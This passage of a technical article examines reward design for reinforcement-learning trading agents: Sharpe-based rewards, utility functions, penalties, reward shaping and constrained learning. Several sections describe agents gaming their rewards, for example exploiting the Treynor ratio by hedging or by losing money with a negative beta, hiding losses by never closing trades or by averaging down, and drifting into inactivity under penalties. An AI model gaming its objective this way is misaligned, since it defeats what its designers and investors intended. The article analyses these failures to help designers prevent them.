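With the differential Sharpe ratio, a gain of 15 per cent is as bad as a loss of 5 per cent.

Saffell trained agents with each reward on ten artificial price series with skewed returns, using ten random initial settings for each series. On average, each group outperformed the other on the ratio it had trained on. The downside group's largest drawdowns were about half the size of the Sharpe group's. In one excerpt, the downside agent stayed out of the market during the Sharpe agent's worst losses. The standard deviation kept rising while the Sharpe agent recovered from a severe drawdown, so the Sharpe reward counted the recovery as risk.

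He then trained an agent with the downside reward to trade dollars against pounds every half hour, using prices from 1996. Over about six months of testing, it earned an annualised return of 15 per cent with a Sharpe ratio of 2.3. Saffell warned that the quoted prices may not have been available to a real trader, and that the agent, which traded about once every five hours, might have learned patterns that nobody could exploit.

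The repair doesn't remove the problem with losing records. If the average return is −1 per cent and the downside deviation is 2 per cent, the agent earns a reward of 0.25 for staying out of the market and 1.5 for losing 10 per cent. This again happens because a negative average is divided by a measure of risk.

### A fixed price for risk

Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading*, dropped the ratio altogether. They trained a currency-trading agent on a quadratic utility, partly because the Sharpe ratio penalises large gains. A utility of this kind usually has the form

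$$U = A - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of returns and $\lambda$ is the risk aversion, which the designer chooses.

This reward also has a peak, at $A + 1/\lambda$. The differential Sharpe ratio peaks at $A + \sigma^2/A$ and, apart from a change of scale, scores a new return just as a quadratic utility with $\lambda = A/\sigma^2$ would. In the example with a peak at 5 per cent, the implied risk aversion is 25. This implied risk aversion changes with the agent's record and becomes negative when the average return does, which explains the attraction to risk after losses. Setting $\lambda$ to 5 moves the peak to 21 per cent and keeps the agent averse to risk whatever its record.

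A quadratic utility also determines how much to invest. The best position is roughly the best position under a log reward, divided by the risk aversion $\lambda$. For the asset in the leverage example, the best position under a log reward is five times the account, so an agent with a risk aversion of 5 would invest its whole account, and one with a risk aversion of 10 would invest half. To set $\lambda$, the designer has to decide how much return the investor would give up for less risk, a decision that supporters of profit-only rewards wanted to avoid.

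In a seven-year test, the agent achieved a compound return of 9.3 per cent after trading and funding costs. Its annualised information ratio, which is like a Sharpe ratio measured against a benchmark, was 0.52. The agent always traded at five in the afternoon New York time, when costs are highest. An earlier study of currency trading with the differential Sharpe ratio had mixed results. Borrageiro and colleagues attribute their improvement over it to better inputs and continuous learning as well as to the utility function, but they don't report how much each change contributed.

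### Combining several measures

Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that relying on any single measure invites reward hacking. They propose a weighted sum of four:

$$\mathcal{R} = w_1 R_{\text{ann}} - w_2\sigma_{\text{down}} + w_3\frac{\mu_p - \mu_b}{\beta} + w_4\frac{R_{\text{ann}} - R_f}{\beta}$$

The first term is the annualised return, and the second subtracts the downside deviation. The third includes $\mu_p - \mu_b$, the average return above a benchmark. The fourth is the Treynor ratio, which divides the annualised return above the risk-free rate by beta. Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 2 tends to rise or fall by 2 per cent when the market rises or falls by 1 per cent.

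Srivastava and colleagues trained agents on daily prices with trading costs of 0.1 per cent. On Nvidia shares, the agent reached a peak profit of 42 per cent with a maximum drawdown of 8 per cent, while rival strategies from a commercial trading platform reached 38 per cent with drawdowns of up to 15 per cent. On Costco shares, the agent's profit peaked at 22 per cent and the rivals' at 20 per cent. The experiments don't show that four measures work better than one, because they covered only a few well-known American shares and compared the agent with existing strategies rather than with agents trained on a simpler reward. The researchers also say that training agents with different weights made them more cautious or more aggressive, but they give no figures.

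One of the formula's two weaknesses is that it mixes time scales. The annualised return covers a year, while the downside deviation covers a single day. With equal weights and a beta of 1, an extra half a percentage point of annual return makes up for a rise in daily downside deviation from 1 to 2 per cent, a trade-off few investors would accept. The paper mentions that designers may rescale the terms, but with this formula rescaling is necessary.

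The other weakness comes from the Treynor ratio, which divides by beta. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays between 0.3 and 3, but their agent can take short positions, which can push beta to zero or below. A portfolio that earns 3 per cent above the risk-free rate has a Treynor ratio of 0.1 if its beta is 0.3, and 1.0 if its beta is 0.03. One that earns 3 per cent below the risk-free rate with a beta of −0.3 also has a ratio of 0.1. The agent could therefore exploit this added measure, raising its reward by hedging away its market exposure or even by losing money with a negative beta.

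### Selling insurance against crashes

Finance researchers had studied ways to manipulate the Sharpe ratio for decades before these composite rewards were proposed. One simple way is to collect small, regular payments for taking on the risk of a rare but disastrous loss.

Consider a strategy that gains 1 dollar with probability 0.99 and loses 150 dollars otherwise. Its average result is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 150 = -0.51$$

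so it loses money in the long run. But the chance of 50 periods without a loss is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 per cent. In such a sample, every return is the same, the standard deviation is zero and the Sharpe ratio is infinite. The downside deviation is zero as well, so Saffell's repair doesn't help.

Selling put options is a realistic example. The seller receives a payment, called a premium, and must compensate the buyer if a price falls below an agreed level. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) describes an invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that did little except sell these options. According to a summary on the economics blog Econbrowser, the fund would have turned $100 million in 1992 into $2.7 billion by 1999, with a gain in every year. The same sum in the S&P 500 would have grown to $367 million. Anyone who saw only the fund's returns would have thought its manager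 was brilliant.

Real funds have done something similar. Goetzmann and colleagues discuss Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. According to press reports they cite, it offered steady profits of 1 to 2 per cent a month unless shares fell very sharply, and it appears to have sold put options on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly 43 million dollars in the fund.

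More data would expose the strategy in the 150-dollar example, because its true Sharpe ratio is negative. But Goetzmann and colleagues showed that a manager with no skill can raise even the true ratio by selling options. In one example, a share index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, and all options are fairly priced. For each unit of the index, the manager sells 0.77 call options, which give away most of any gain above 12 per cent, and 2.58 put options, which add to any loss beyond 12 per cent. This raises the ratio to 0.743, but if the index falls by 30 per cent, the manager loses about 75 per cent.

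Selling the call options exploits the same flaw that gives the differential Sharpe ratio a peak. Very high returns hurt the Sharpe ratio by raising the standard deviation more than they help it by raising the average return, so the manager can raise the ratio by selling them. Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the next year. A fund with one such analyst for every industry would never have a losing year, yet its Sharpe ratio would be only 4.26, because some years would be much better than others.

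Most trading agents in the research literature can't sell options, but they can produce similar returns by adding to losing positions. Suppose an agent bets 1 dollar on a fair coin toss, doubles its bet after every loss, and stops after its first win or its seventh loss in a row. It gains 1 dollar with probability 127/128 and loses 127 dollars otherwise. The chance of 50 sequences without a loss is about 68 per cent, and a reward that depends only on the results of completed sequences would then be calculated from 50 identical gains. Marking the account to market after every toss makes the risk easier to detect, because the losses within each sequence then count towards the standard deviation.

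When the training data include a crash, a risk-adjusted reward can penalise it heavily. With an average return of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a loss of 40 per cent gives a differential Sharpe ratio of about −125, while a gain of 1 per cent gives 0.25. But crashes are rare. Lo calculated that if an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, estimating that chance with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 475 years of data. Moving averages add to the problem because they give older returns less weight. With $\eta = 0.01$, a crash 300 steps ago has only about 5 per cent of the weight of a new one.

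Choosing the best of many results also makes lucky strategies look skilful. Lo considered 30 funds whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero, and whose measured ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest measured ratio among the 30 will be 2.04. A designer who trains 30 agents and keeps the one with the highest ratio makes the same kind of selection, and training itself compares far more than 30 policies.

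### Manipulation-proof measures

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, start from the observation that anyone judged by a measure has a reason to game it. In the journal version of 2007, they show that a measure which resists such gaming exists under certain conditions, and that it resembles an average of a power utility function over the history of returns. The formula is

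$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\Delta t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+R_t}{1+R_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of periods, $\Delta t$ is the length of each period in years, $R_{f,t}$ is the risk-free rate for the period and $\rho$ is the risk aversion. The result is the steady return above the risk-free rate that would be as good as the actual, uneven returns.

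The table compares two strategies, assuming a risk-free rate of zero and $\Delta t = 1$. The crash-prone strategy gains 1 per cent with probability 0.99 and loses 40 per cent otherwise. The uneven strategy gains 5 per cent or loses 4 per cent with equal probability.

| Measure, using the true probabilities | Crash-prone strategy | Uneven strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.59% | 0.50% |
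| Sharpe ratio | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| Manipulation-proof measure, $\rho = 3$ | 0.09% | 0.20% |
| Manipulation-proof measure, $\rho = 2$ | 0.31% | 0.30% |

The Sharpe ratio is higher for the crash-prone strategy. With a risk aversion of 3, the manipulation-proof measure is higher for the uneven one, because the power function gives a loss of 40 per cent much more weight than the variance does. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, notes that manipulating the usual measures generally means taking risks that the variance doesn't reflect.

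The measure is also easy to turn into a reward. If $\rho = 3$, the risk-free rate is zero and the number of periods is fixed, the measure is highest when the average of $(1+R_t)^{-2}$ is lowest, so the designer can use $-(1+R_t)^{-2}$ as the reward at each step. This reward requires no moving averages and doesn't depend on earlier returns, so the agent has no reason to increase its leverage after losses.

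With $\rho = 2$, the reward has the same form as the utility function of Harriet, the most cautious investor in Samuelson's example, but it is applied to each period's growth instead of final wealth. The designer still has to choose $\rho$, and in the table, lowering it from 3 to 2 puts the crash-prone strategy narrowly ahead.

The measure also can't detect the risk of a crash when the record is too short to include one. In the 60 per cent of 50-period samples without a crash, the crash-prone strategy scores about 1 per cent, the same as a riskless investment with the same return. "Manipulation-proof" means only that a manager without skill can't expect to raise the score by gaming it.

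Designing pay for managers is even harder than measuring their performance. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that no pay scheme based only on returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, even with delayed bonuses or penalties for poor results. Some performance measures, by contrast, do resist manipulation, according to the paper. It concludes that investors need to see the managers' positions and strategies. The designer of a trading agent can easily see what it holds, because the simulator records every position. If the agent sells a put option, the designer can see it that day, perhaps years before it causes a loss, and immediately subtract a penalty from the reward.

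## The view that losses and risky positions should carry penalties

A penalty reduces the agent's reward when a particular harm occurs or when the agent holds a position that could lead to one. An agent that sells insurance against crashes, for example, can then learn from thousands of small penalties instead of one rare disaster. Designers can also penalize forbidden conduct, such as market manipulation, in the same way.

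The designer can also adjust the size of a penalty by changing its weight. If a trained agent still holds too much stock, the designer raises the weight and trains it again. Saidd's currency simulator has separate weights for overtrading, heavy use of margin, forced liquidation and adding to losing positions. It also logs each component of the reward at every step, so the designer can check which penalty is responsible if the agent behaves oddly. This is harder with a Sharpe ratio, which combines return and risk into one number.

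### Forms of penalty

Most of these rewards start with profit and subtract one or more of the following amounts.

| Penalty | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| Losses counted $k$ times | $(k-1)\max(V_t - V_{t+1},\,0)$ |
| Variance | $\lambda\sigma^2$ |
| Drawdown | $\lambda D_t^2$ |
| Inventory | $\nu q_t^2$ |
| Low cash | $\max(0,\,c_{\min} - c_t)$ |
| Fixed charge | $F$, if the final account is below a threshold |
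| Tail loss | $\lambda\,\text{CVaR}$ |

Here $D_t$ is the current drawdown as a fraction of the account's highest value, $q_t$ is the number of units the agent holds, and $c_t$ is its cash. The designer chooses the weights $k$, $\lambda$, $\nu$ and $F$. Because $q_t$ is squared, the penalty grows faster than the position. With $\nu = 0.01$, the penalty is 1 dollar a step for holding 10 shares and 100 dollars a step for holding 100.

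Xia, Shi and Lin (2023), in *Stock Trading Strategy Developing Based on Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied daily losses by 1.05 in the reward for an agent trading 29 large American shares. In a test from July 2020 to October 2021, the agent earned 41.5 per cent a year with a Sharpe ratio of 2.28, compared with 40.8 per cent and 2.01 for an agent with a plain profit reward. But the penalised agent had the larger maximum drawdown, about 9.5 per cent compared with about 8. The penalty applies to each losing day separately, so ten losing days in a row are penalised the same as ten scattered ones. The differences could also be due to chance, since the test covers a single period in which the market mostly rose.

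A drawdown penalty does depend on the order of gains and losses. In *GIFT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the squared drawdown from a portfolio agent's reward and had a language model choose the weight before testing began. In technology shares, the agent had a smaller maximum drawdown than an ordinary agent in all six test periods. In energy shares, it had a larger one in four of the first five test periods. The language model also added other reward terms and new inputs, so the results don't show the effect of the drawdown penalty alone.

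Hanetho penalised his natural gas agents for variance, calculated over the last 60 steps. He tested four weights on prices from 2017 to 2022. The table shows averages over four types of agent, with ten runs of each.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Annual return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.7% | 59.1% | 0.53 | 71.0% |
| 0.01 | 31.4% | 38.3% | 0.82 | 56.2% |
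| 0.1 | 20.2% | 26.2% | 0.72 | 40.4% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 24.3% | 0.68 | 39.4% |

Hanetho writes that agents with weights above 0.1 hardly participate in the market. That seems too strong, because agents with a weight of 0.2 still earned 16.8 per cent a year and had drawdowns of nearly 40 per cent. The smallest weight, 0.01, subtracts only about 1 per cent of the average profit for an agent with the returns in the first row, yet the standard deviation fell by a third. Such a small penalty would hardly change which policy is best, so it may have worked mainly by affecting training. The right weight depends on the learning method too. At 0.1, one type of agent earned 37.1 per cent a year and another earned 9.1 per cent.

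CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. For a loss $L$ and a share $\alpha$ of worst cases, it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_c\left\{c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(L - c,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

For the strategy that gains 1 dollar with probability 0.99 and loses 150 dollars otherwise, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes consist of the 1 per cent in which it loses 150 dollars and another 4 per cent in which it gains 1 dollar. The CVaR, the average loss across those outcomes, is therefore (0.01 × 150 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.05, or 29.20 dollars. Unlike variance, CVaR doesn't treat unusually large gains as risk, but it takes a lot of data to estimate. If a sample doesn't include the 150-dollar loss, the strategy's estimated CVaR is −1, which means a gain of 1 dollar. An estimate from 400 episodes uses only the worst 20.

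A designer who uses several penalties has to balance their weights against each other and against profit. Saidd fixed the weights before the main experiments so that profit would remain the dominant signal, and penalized adding to losing positions more heavily than adding to winning ones. He calls the weights a calibrated baseline and doesn't claim they suit every market.

His program also clips the total reward, raising anything below a set minimum to that minimum. Clipping can stop extreme values from disrupting training, but it also limits how much a large loss can lower the reward. If the minimum were −10, the strategy with the 150-dollar loss would have an expected reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, although it loses 51 cents on average. Adding a penalty for that loss would have no effect, because the reward is already at its minimum.

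### Reducing the reward for speculation

A market maker earns the spread by buying slightly below the middle of the market and selling slightly above it. Between a purchase and a sale it holds inventory, which gains or loses value as the price moves. Spooner, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted their agent to earn money from the spread and not from bets on the price. They wrote the profit at each step as

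$$\Psi_t = \psi_t + q_t\,\Delta m_t$$

where $\psi_t$ is the profit from trading at better prices than the middle price, $q_t$ is the inventory and $\Delta m_t$ is the change in the middle price. They then compared three rewards:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Plain profit:}\quad & \Psi_t\\
\text{Symmetric dampening:}\quad & \Psi_t - \eta\,q_t\,\Delta m_t\\
\text{Asymmetric dampening:}\quad & \Psi_t - \max(0,\ \eta\,q_t\,\Delta m_t)
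\end{aligned}$$

With $\eta = 0.6$, symmetric dampening removes 60 per cent of both gains and losses on inventory, while asymmetric dampening removes 60 per cent of the gains only.

Suppose the agent earns 2 dollars from the spread and holds inventory that is equally likely to gain or lose 100 dollars. The expected reward is 2 dollars under both plain profit and symmetric dampening, because gains and losses cancel. With asymmetric dampening, the reward is 42 dollars if the inventory gains value and −98 if it loses value, an average of −28, so the agent has a strong reason to get rid of the inventory.

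Spooner and colleagues tested the rewards on ten European shares, using order data from January to August 2010. They trained each agent for 1,000 simulated days and tested it on 40 later days. The table shows the average daily profit and its standard deviation. Profits are in units of 10,000 times the share's average spread, so that profits on cheap and expensive shares can be compared.

| Share | Plain profit | Symmetric, $\eta = 0.6$ | Asymmetric, $\eta = 0.6$ |
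|---|---|---|---|
| UniCredit | 4.25 ± 42.76 | 12.41 ± 143.46 | 0.08 ± 2.21 |
| Generali | 9.05 ± 37.81 | 9.07 ± 68.39 | −0.10 ± 1.04 |
| GSK | 13.45 ± 29.91 | 30.04 ± 135.89 | 9.59 ± 10.72 |
| HSBC | −12.45 ± 155.31 | −11.80 ± 214.15 | 13.88 ± 10.60 |
| ING | −11.01 ± 343.28 | 90.05 ± 446.09 | −6.74 ± 68.80 |
| Legal & General | 2.53 ± 37.24 | 5.54 ± 119.86 | 4.08 ± 7.73 |
| London Stock Exchange | 5.94 ± 18.55 | 8.62 ± 27.23 | 1.23 ± 1.80 |
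| Nokia | −10.08 ± 52.10 | −4.40 ± 84.93 | 0.52 ± 3.29 |
| Santander | 39.59 ± 255.68 | 27.38 ± 155.93 | 5.79 ± 13.24 |
| Vodafone | 6.65 ± 37.26 | 8.87 ± 93.14 | 9.63 ± 6.94 |

Asymmetric dampening lowered the standard deviation for every share, by a factor of 3 to 36. Average profit rose for five shares and fell for five. Symmetric dampening raised average profit for nine shares, but it also raised the standard deviation for nine. With results this variable and only 40 test days, most of the differences in average profit could be luck, but the fall in standard deviation under asymmetric dampening is too large and consistent to be luck.

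Spooner and colleagues also varied $\eta$ for HSBC. The agent's inventory began to shrink when $\eta$ reached about 0.05, and by about 0.1 the agent held small positions instead of large ones. Training also became more stable. They suggest that large gains and losses on inventory had been obscuring the small profits from the spread, making it hard for the agent to learn what its quotes were worth.

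Asymmetric dampening works much like counting losses several times. With $\eta = 0.6$, a dollar lost on inventory counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained there. But profit from the spread still counts in full, so the agent can keep trading and avoid the penalty by selling its inventory quickly.

Even the final version of the agent, which combined asymmetric dampening with a better description of the market, may have done very little on some stocks. It held an average of one UniCredit share, although each of its orders was for 1,000 shares, so it must have had no position almost all the time.

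### A penalised agent that earned more

A penalty can increase profit as well as reduce risk, at least in one small experiment. Nand and Guney compared two versions of their market maker over 400 episodes on simulated share prices. Both received realised profit as their reward. The penalty entered through the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In one version the loss was simply minus the profit $p_t$. In the other it was

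$$-p_t + \max(0,\,c_{\min} - c_t) + \max\left(0,\,(i_t - i_{\max})\,S_t\right)$$

where $c_t$ is cash, $i_t$ is inventory and $S_t$ is the share price. The penalty is zero while the agent has enough cash and not too much stock. Outside those limits it is severe. In the paper's example of a market maker that buys at 10.00 dollars and sells at 10.10, the profit on a share is 10 cents. Holding one share too many would cost about 10 dollars at every step.

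The profit-only agent repeatedly earned a reward of zero, and its total profit stayed flat for long stretches. Nand and Guney think it had learned that most trades lose money and was quoting prices that few traders would accept. The penalised agent generally quoted a narrower spread and earned much more in total. Its episodes ended sooner than the profit-only agent's at first, but grew longer as it learned.

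Nand and Guney conjecture that the penalty kept the agent from making trades that would leave it short of cash or stuck with unsold stock, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that the penalty discouraged inactivity. An agent with too much stock or too little cash is penalized at every step until it sells something, so it can't settle on quotes that nobody accepts.

The evidence is thin. The experiment used one artificial share with constant volatility and normally distributed returns, which rules out the sudden crashes that penalties should guard against. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between random starting points, or seeds. Training can turn out very differently from one seed to the next, so the profit-only agent may have had an unlucky seed.

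### When the agent stops trading

In most other experiments, the penalised agent is the one that stops trading. Consider an even-money trade that wins with probability $p$, with losses counted $k$ times. For each dollar staked, the expected reward is $p - k(1-p)$, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 2$, the agent rejects every trade that wins less than 66.7 per cent of the time. If its best trades win 60 per cent of the time, it will learn not to trade, and the investor will miss an expected profit of 20 cents per dollar the agent could have staked.

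In real markets, much smaller values of $k$ are enough. Take an asset with an average daily return of 0.05 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 per cent. If its returns follow a normal distribution, the average daily loss, counting days with a gain as zero, is about 0.37 per cent. The penalty subtracts $k - 1$ times this amount, which removes more than a third of the average return at $k = 1.05$ and all of it at about 1.13. When Xia and colleagues tried values larger than 1.05, their agent stopped trading, which fits this calculation. They explained the behaviour as a way to avoid losses from trading fees.

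The limit also depends on how often the designer calculates the reward. If the agent holds the same asset but receives its reward monthly, many daily gains and losses cancel before the penalty applies, and $k$ can rise to about 1.78 before holding the asset stops being worthwhile. A designer who copies a penalty weight from a monthly model into a daily one may therefore get an agent that does nothing.

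Counting losses $k$ times also does little to limit the size of a trade. With $k = 2$ and a 70 per cent chance of winning, the expected reward is 10 cents for every dollar staked, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by staking everything. On the last bet of an episode it would accept a 30 per cent chance of ruin, though it would refuse to stake even a dollar on a bet that wins 65 per cent of the time. A variance penalty does limit trade size, because it grows with the square of the position.

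Inventory penalties can also lead to inactivity. In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025) trained market makers on a year of orders for Amazon shares, using asymmetric dampening and, in some versions, a squared inventory penalty. The agents learned to trade very rarely, and the penalty made this worse. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, Lejmi (2026) reports that the trained agent chose not to trade between 61.1 and 97.7 per cent of the time across three seeds. Lejmi explains that any charge for holding inventory is smallest when the agent holds none, so a term meant to control risk ends up rewarding inaction.

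Removing the option not to trade doesn't help much. When Lejmi removed it, the agent mostly switched to quoting prices so far from the market price that nobody traded with it. Lejmi also tried scaling the reward by the volume traded, as Mohl and colleagues had suggested, but that didn't work. He eventually replaced the inventory penalty with a hard limit outside the reward.

An agent can also stop trading because every policy it can find loses money, which makes not trading the best choice even under a profit-only reward. None of Mohl and colleagues' market makers earned a net profit, and agents that had to submit orders at every step did much worse than those that could stay out. The inventory penalty improved the average account value, perhaps because it kept the agent out of losing trades. A no-trade policy therefore shows that the penalty is bad only if the agent could have traded profitably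 without it.

### When a penalty encourages gambling

A fixed penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose the designer subtracts 10 from the reward if the agent finishes the episode with less money than it started with. The agent is down 5 dollars and has one chance left to trade. It can stop or stake 5 dollars on an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.45.

| Choice | Result | Profit | Charge | Reward |
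|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Certain | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| Bet | Wins (0.45) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet | Loses (0.55) | −10 | −10 | −20 |

The expected reward for betting is 0.55 × −20 = −11, so the agent bets. The bet loses 50 cents on average, so a profit-only agent would have stopped. The charge makes the agent reckless because the agent already faces the charge, and losing more money doesn't increase it.

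Raising the charge makes this worse. With a charge of $F$, the agent prefers the bet whenever its chance of winning is above

$$\frac{5}{10 + F}$$

When $F$ is 10, the agent accepts any chance above 25 per cent, and when $F$ is 90, any chance above 5 per cent. A designer who notices the agent taking wild bets near the end of an episode might increase the penalty, which would make the bets wilder.

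The same penalty that leads the agent to accept bets with a negative expected profit after a loss also makes it too cautious before it has lost anything. If its balance equals its starting sum and it can stake 5 dollars on a bet that wins 55 per cent of the time, the expected reward is 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 15 = −4, so it declines the bet even though the expected profit is positive.

The designer can fix this by making the charge grow with the loss. Suppose the charge is 2 dollars for every dollar below the starting sum. Stopping at a loss of 5 still gives a reward of −15, but losing the bet now gives −30. The expected reward for betting is therefore −16.50, so the agent stops. Squared penalties discourage such bets even more. If an account is 10 per cent below its peak, a fair bet that moves the drawdown to either 5 or 15 per cent leaves the average drawdown unchanged but raises the average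 squared drawdown from 0.0100 to 0.0125.

Penalties at the end of an episode have affected real trading agents too, though less extremely. Mohl and colleagues also trained an agent to buy or sell 600 shares within 64 steps, with a penalty for any shares left over. Early in training, it learned to avoid the penalty by trading much faster than a standard strategy that spreads the order evenly over time. The researchers think the penalty probably caused this haste. The agent still had lower trading costs than the standard strategy, so trading faster did no obvious harm in this case.

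### Losses that the agent never closes

An agent can sometimes avoid a penalty without avoiding the harm by changing the quantity the penalty measures. The simplest case is a penalty that applies only to closed trades. Suppose losses count twice and the agent has an open loss of 10 dollars. Closing the position gives a reward of −20, while holding it until the episode ends gives zero if the simulator never closes it. The investor still has the loss, which may have grown.

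Forcing the agent to close all positions at the end removes only part of the incentive to delay losses. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of −20 that arrives 100 steps later counts as −7.32 today. So the agent gains by waiting, even if it expects the price not to change.

The agent can also hide a loss by buying more. Suppose it bought 100 shares at 100 dollars and the price has fallen to 90. If it buys another 100 shares, its average purchase price drops to 95, so it can sell everything without recording a loss once the price rises to 95. But every further fall of 1 dollar now costs it 200 dollars instead of 100. Saidd's heavier penalty for adding to losing positions addresses this directly. Marking the account to market is a more general solution, because the loss then counts when the price falls and the agent gains nothing by keeping the position open.

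### Penalties that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add terms to a reward to help the agent learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives each state a number, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

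whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted terms cancel in the middle, leaving

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this term changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

For example, let the potential be −2 for each share the agent holds, with no discounting. Buying 3 shares lowers the reward by 6, holding them leaves it unchanged, and selling them raises it by 6. An ordinary inventory penalty of 2 per share per step would subtract 60 over ten steps and return none of it when the agent sells. The shaping term gives the agent immediate feedback when its inventory changes, but it doesn't make holding inventory less attractive overall.

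*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the final state of an episode depends on the policy, so any potential left over at the end can change which policy is best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the remedy of setting the potential to zero in every final state.

For a trading agent, this leads to an odd result at bankruptcy. Suppose the potential is −2 for every dollar of drawdown, and the account falls from 100 dollars to 20. The shaping term has then subtracted 160 from the agent's reward. If the agent loses the last 20 dollars and the episode ends, the potential returns to zero and the shaping term adds the 160 back, so there is no net penalty for ruin. If the designer instead keeps the potential at −200 in the bankrupt state, the agent receives a net penalty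 of 200, but the guarantee no longer applies.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the potential-based form is necessary. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may change the best policy, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant. The paper traces some well-known failures of reward shaping to terms that lacked this form. The 5-dollar bonus for every sale at a gain, which led an agent to sell its position in twenty pieces, also lacks this form.

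The investor adds risk penalties to change the best policy, because the policy with the highest expected profit takes too much risk. This means the designer can't rely on the theorem to rule out side effects and has to check the form and weight of each penalty separately.

Shaping is still useful after the designer has chosen a penalised reward. If the real penalty arrives only at the end of an episode, a potential function can give the agent earlier feedback without changing which policy is optimal.

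A similar method can help agents that stop trading for the wrong reason. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) deals with solar power producers, who pay or receive money when their output differs from what they sold the day before. Most of that amount may depend on the weather, and it led agents towards inactivity during training. The solution was to subtract the result of not trading from the reward. If a producer would lose 1,000 euros without trading and 990 with a good trade, the rewards become 0 and 10. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent can more easily learn that the trade helped.

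This works only if trading is the best policy under the reward. If losses count double and the agent's best trades win 60 per cent of the time, inactivity earns the most reward, and the designer has to change the penalty.

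## The view that risk limits belong outside the reward

If the reward only penalizes breaking a risk limit, an agent will still break the limit when it expects the extra profit to exceed the penalty. Suppose an investor never wants to hold more than 1,000 shares of one company, and the designer subtracts 500 dollars from the reward at every step in which the agent holds more. If the agent expects to earn an extra 800 dollars in one step by holding 5,000 shares, breaking the limit raises its expected reward by 300 dollars. With a penalty of 10,000 dollars, the agent would still break the limit if it expected to earn more than that by doing so, and its profit forecast may be wrong.

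The penalty also stops working when training ends, because a trained agent usually just follows its policy and no longer loses 500 dollars of reward for an oversized position. In a market state unlike anything in the training data, it may take such a position anyway.

Supporters of outside limits conclude that the designer should make it impossible for unacceptable events to happen. For example, a separate program can reject any order that would take the position above 1,000 shares, however much profit the agent expects. Lejmi did something similar when inventory penalties made his market maker stop trading. But some methods that researchers call constraints operate only during training, so they are closer to penalties than to limits.

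### Turning a limit into a learned penalty

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent has a cost as well as a reward. The cost can be anything the designer wants to limit, such as inventory or drawdown. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

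Here $J$ is again expected total reward, $J_C$ is expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit. Most learning methods can't handle the condition directly, so designers rewrite it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\left[J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)\right]$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the minimum over $\lambda$ is minus infinity, so that policy can't be the best one. If it stays within the limit, the minimum is simply its reward. In practice, the program alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

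$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. It is a penalty weight that the program learns.

For example, suppose an agent that holds $q$ shares has an expected profit of $20q - q^2$ dollars, because large positions are expensive to trade. Without a limit it holds 10 shares, but the investor wants it to hold at most 6. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per share, the best position is $(20 - \lambda)/2$. The table shows the first five rounds with a step size of 3.

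| Round | Penalty per share | Shares held | Difference from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +4 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 4 | 9 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | +0.25 |

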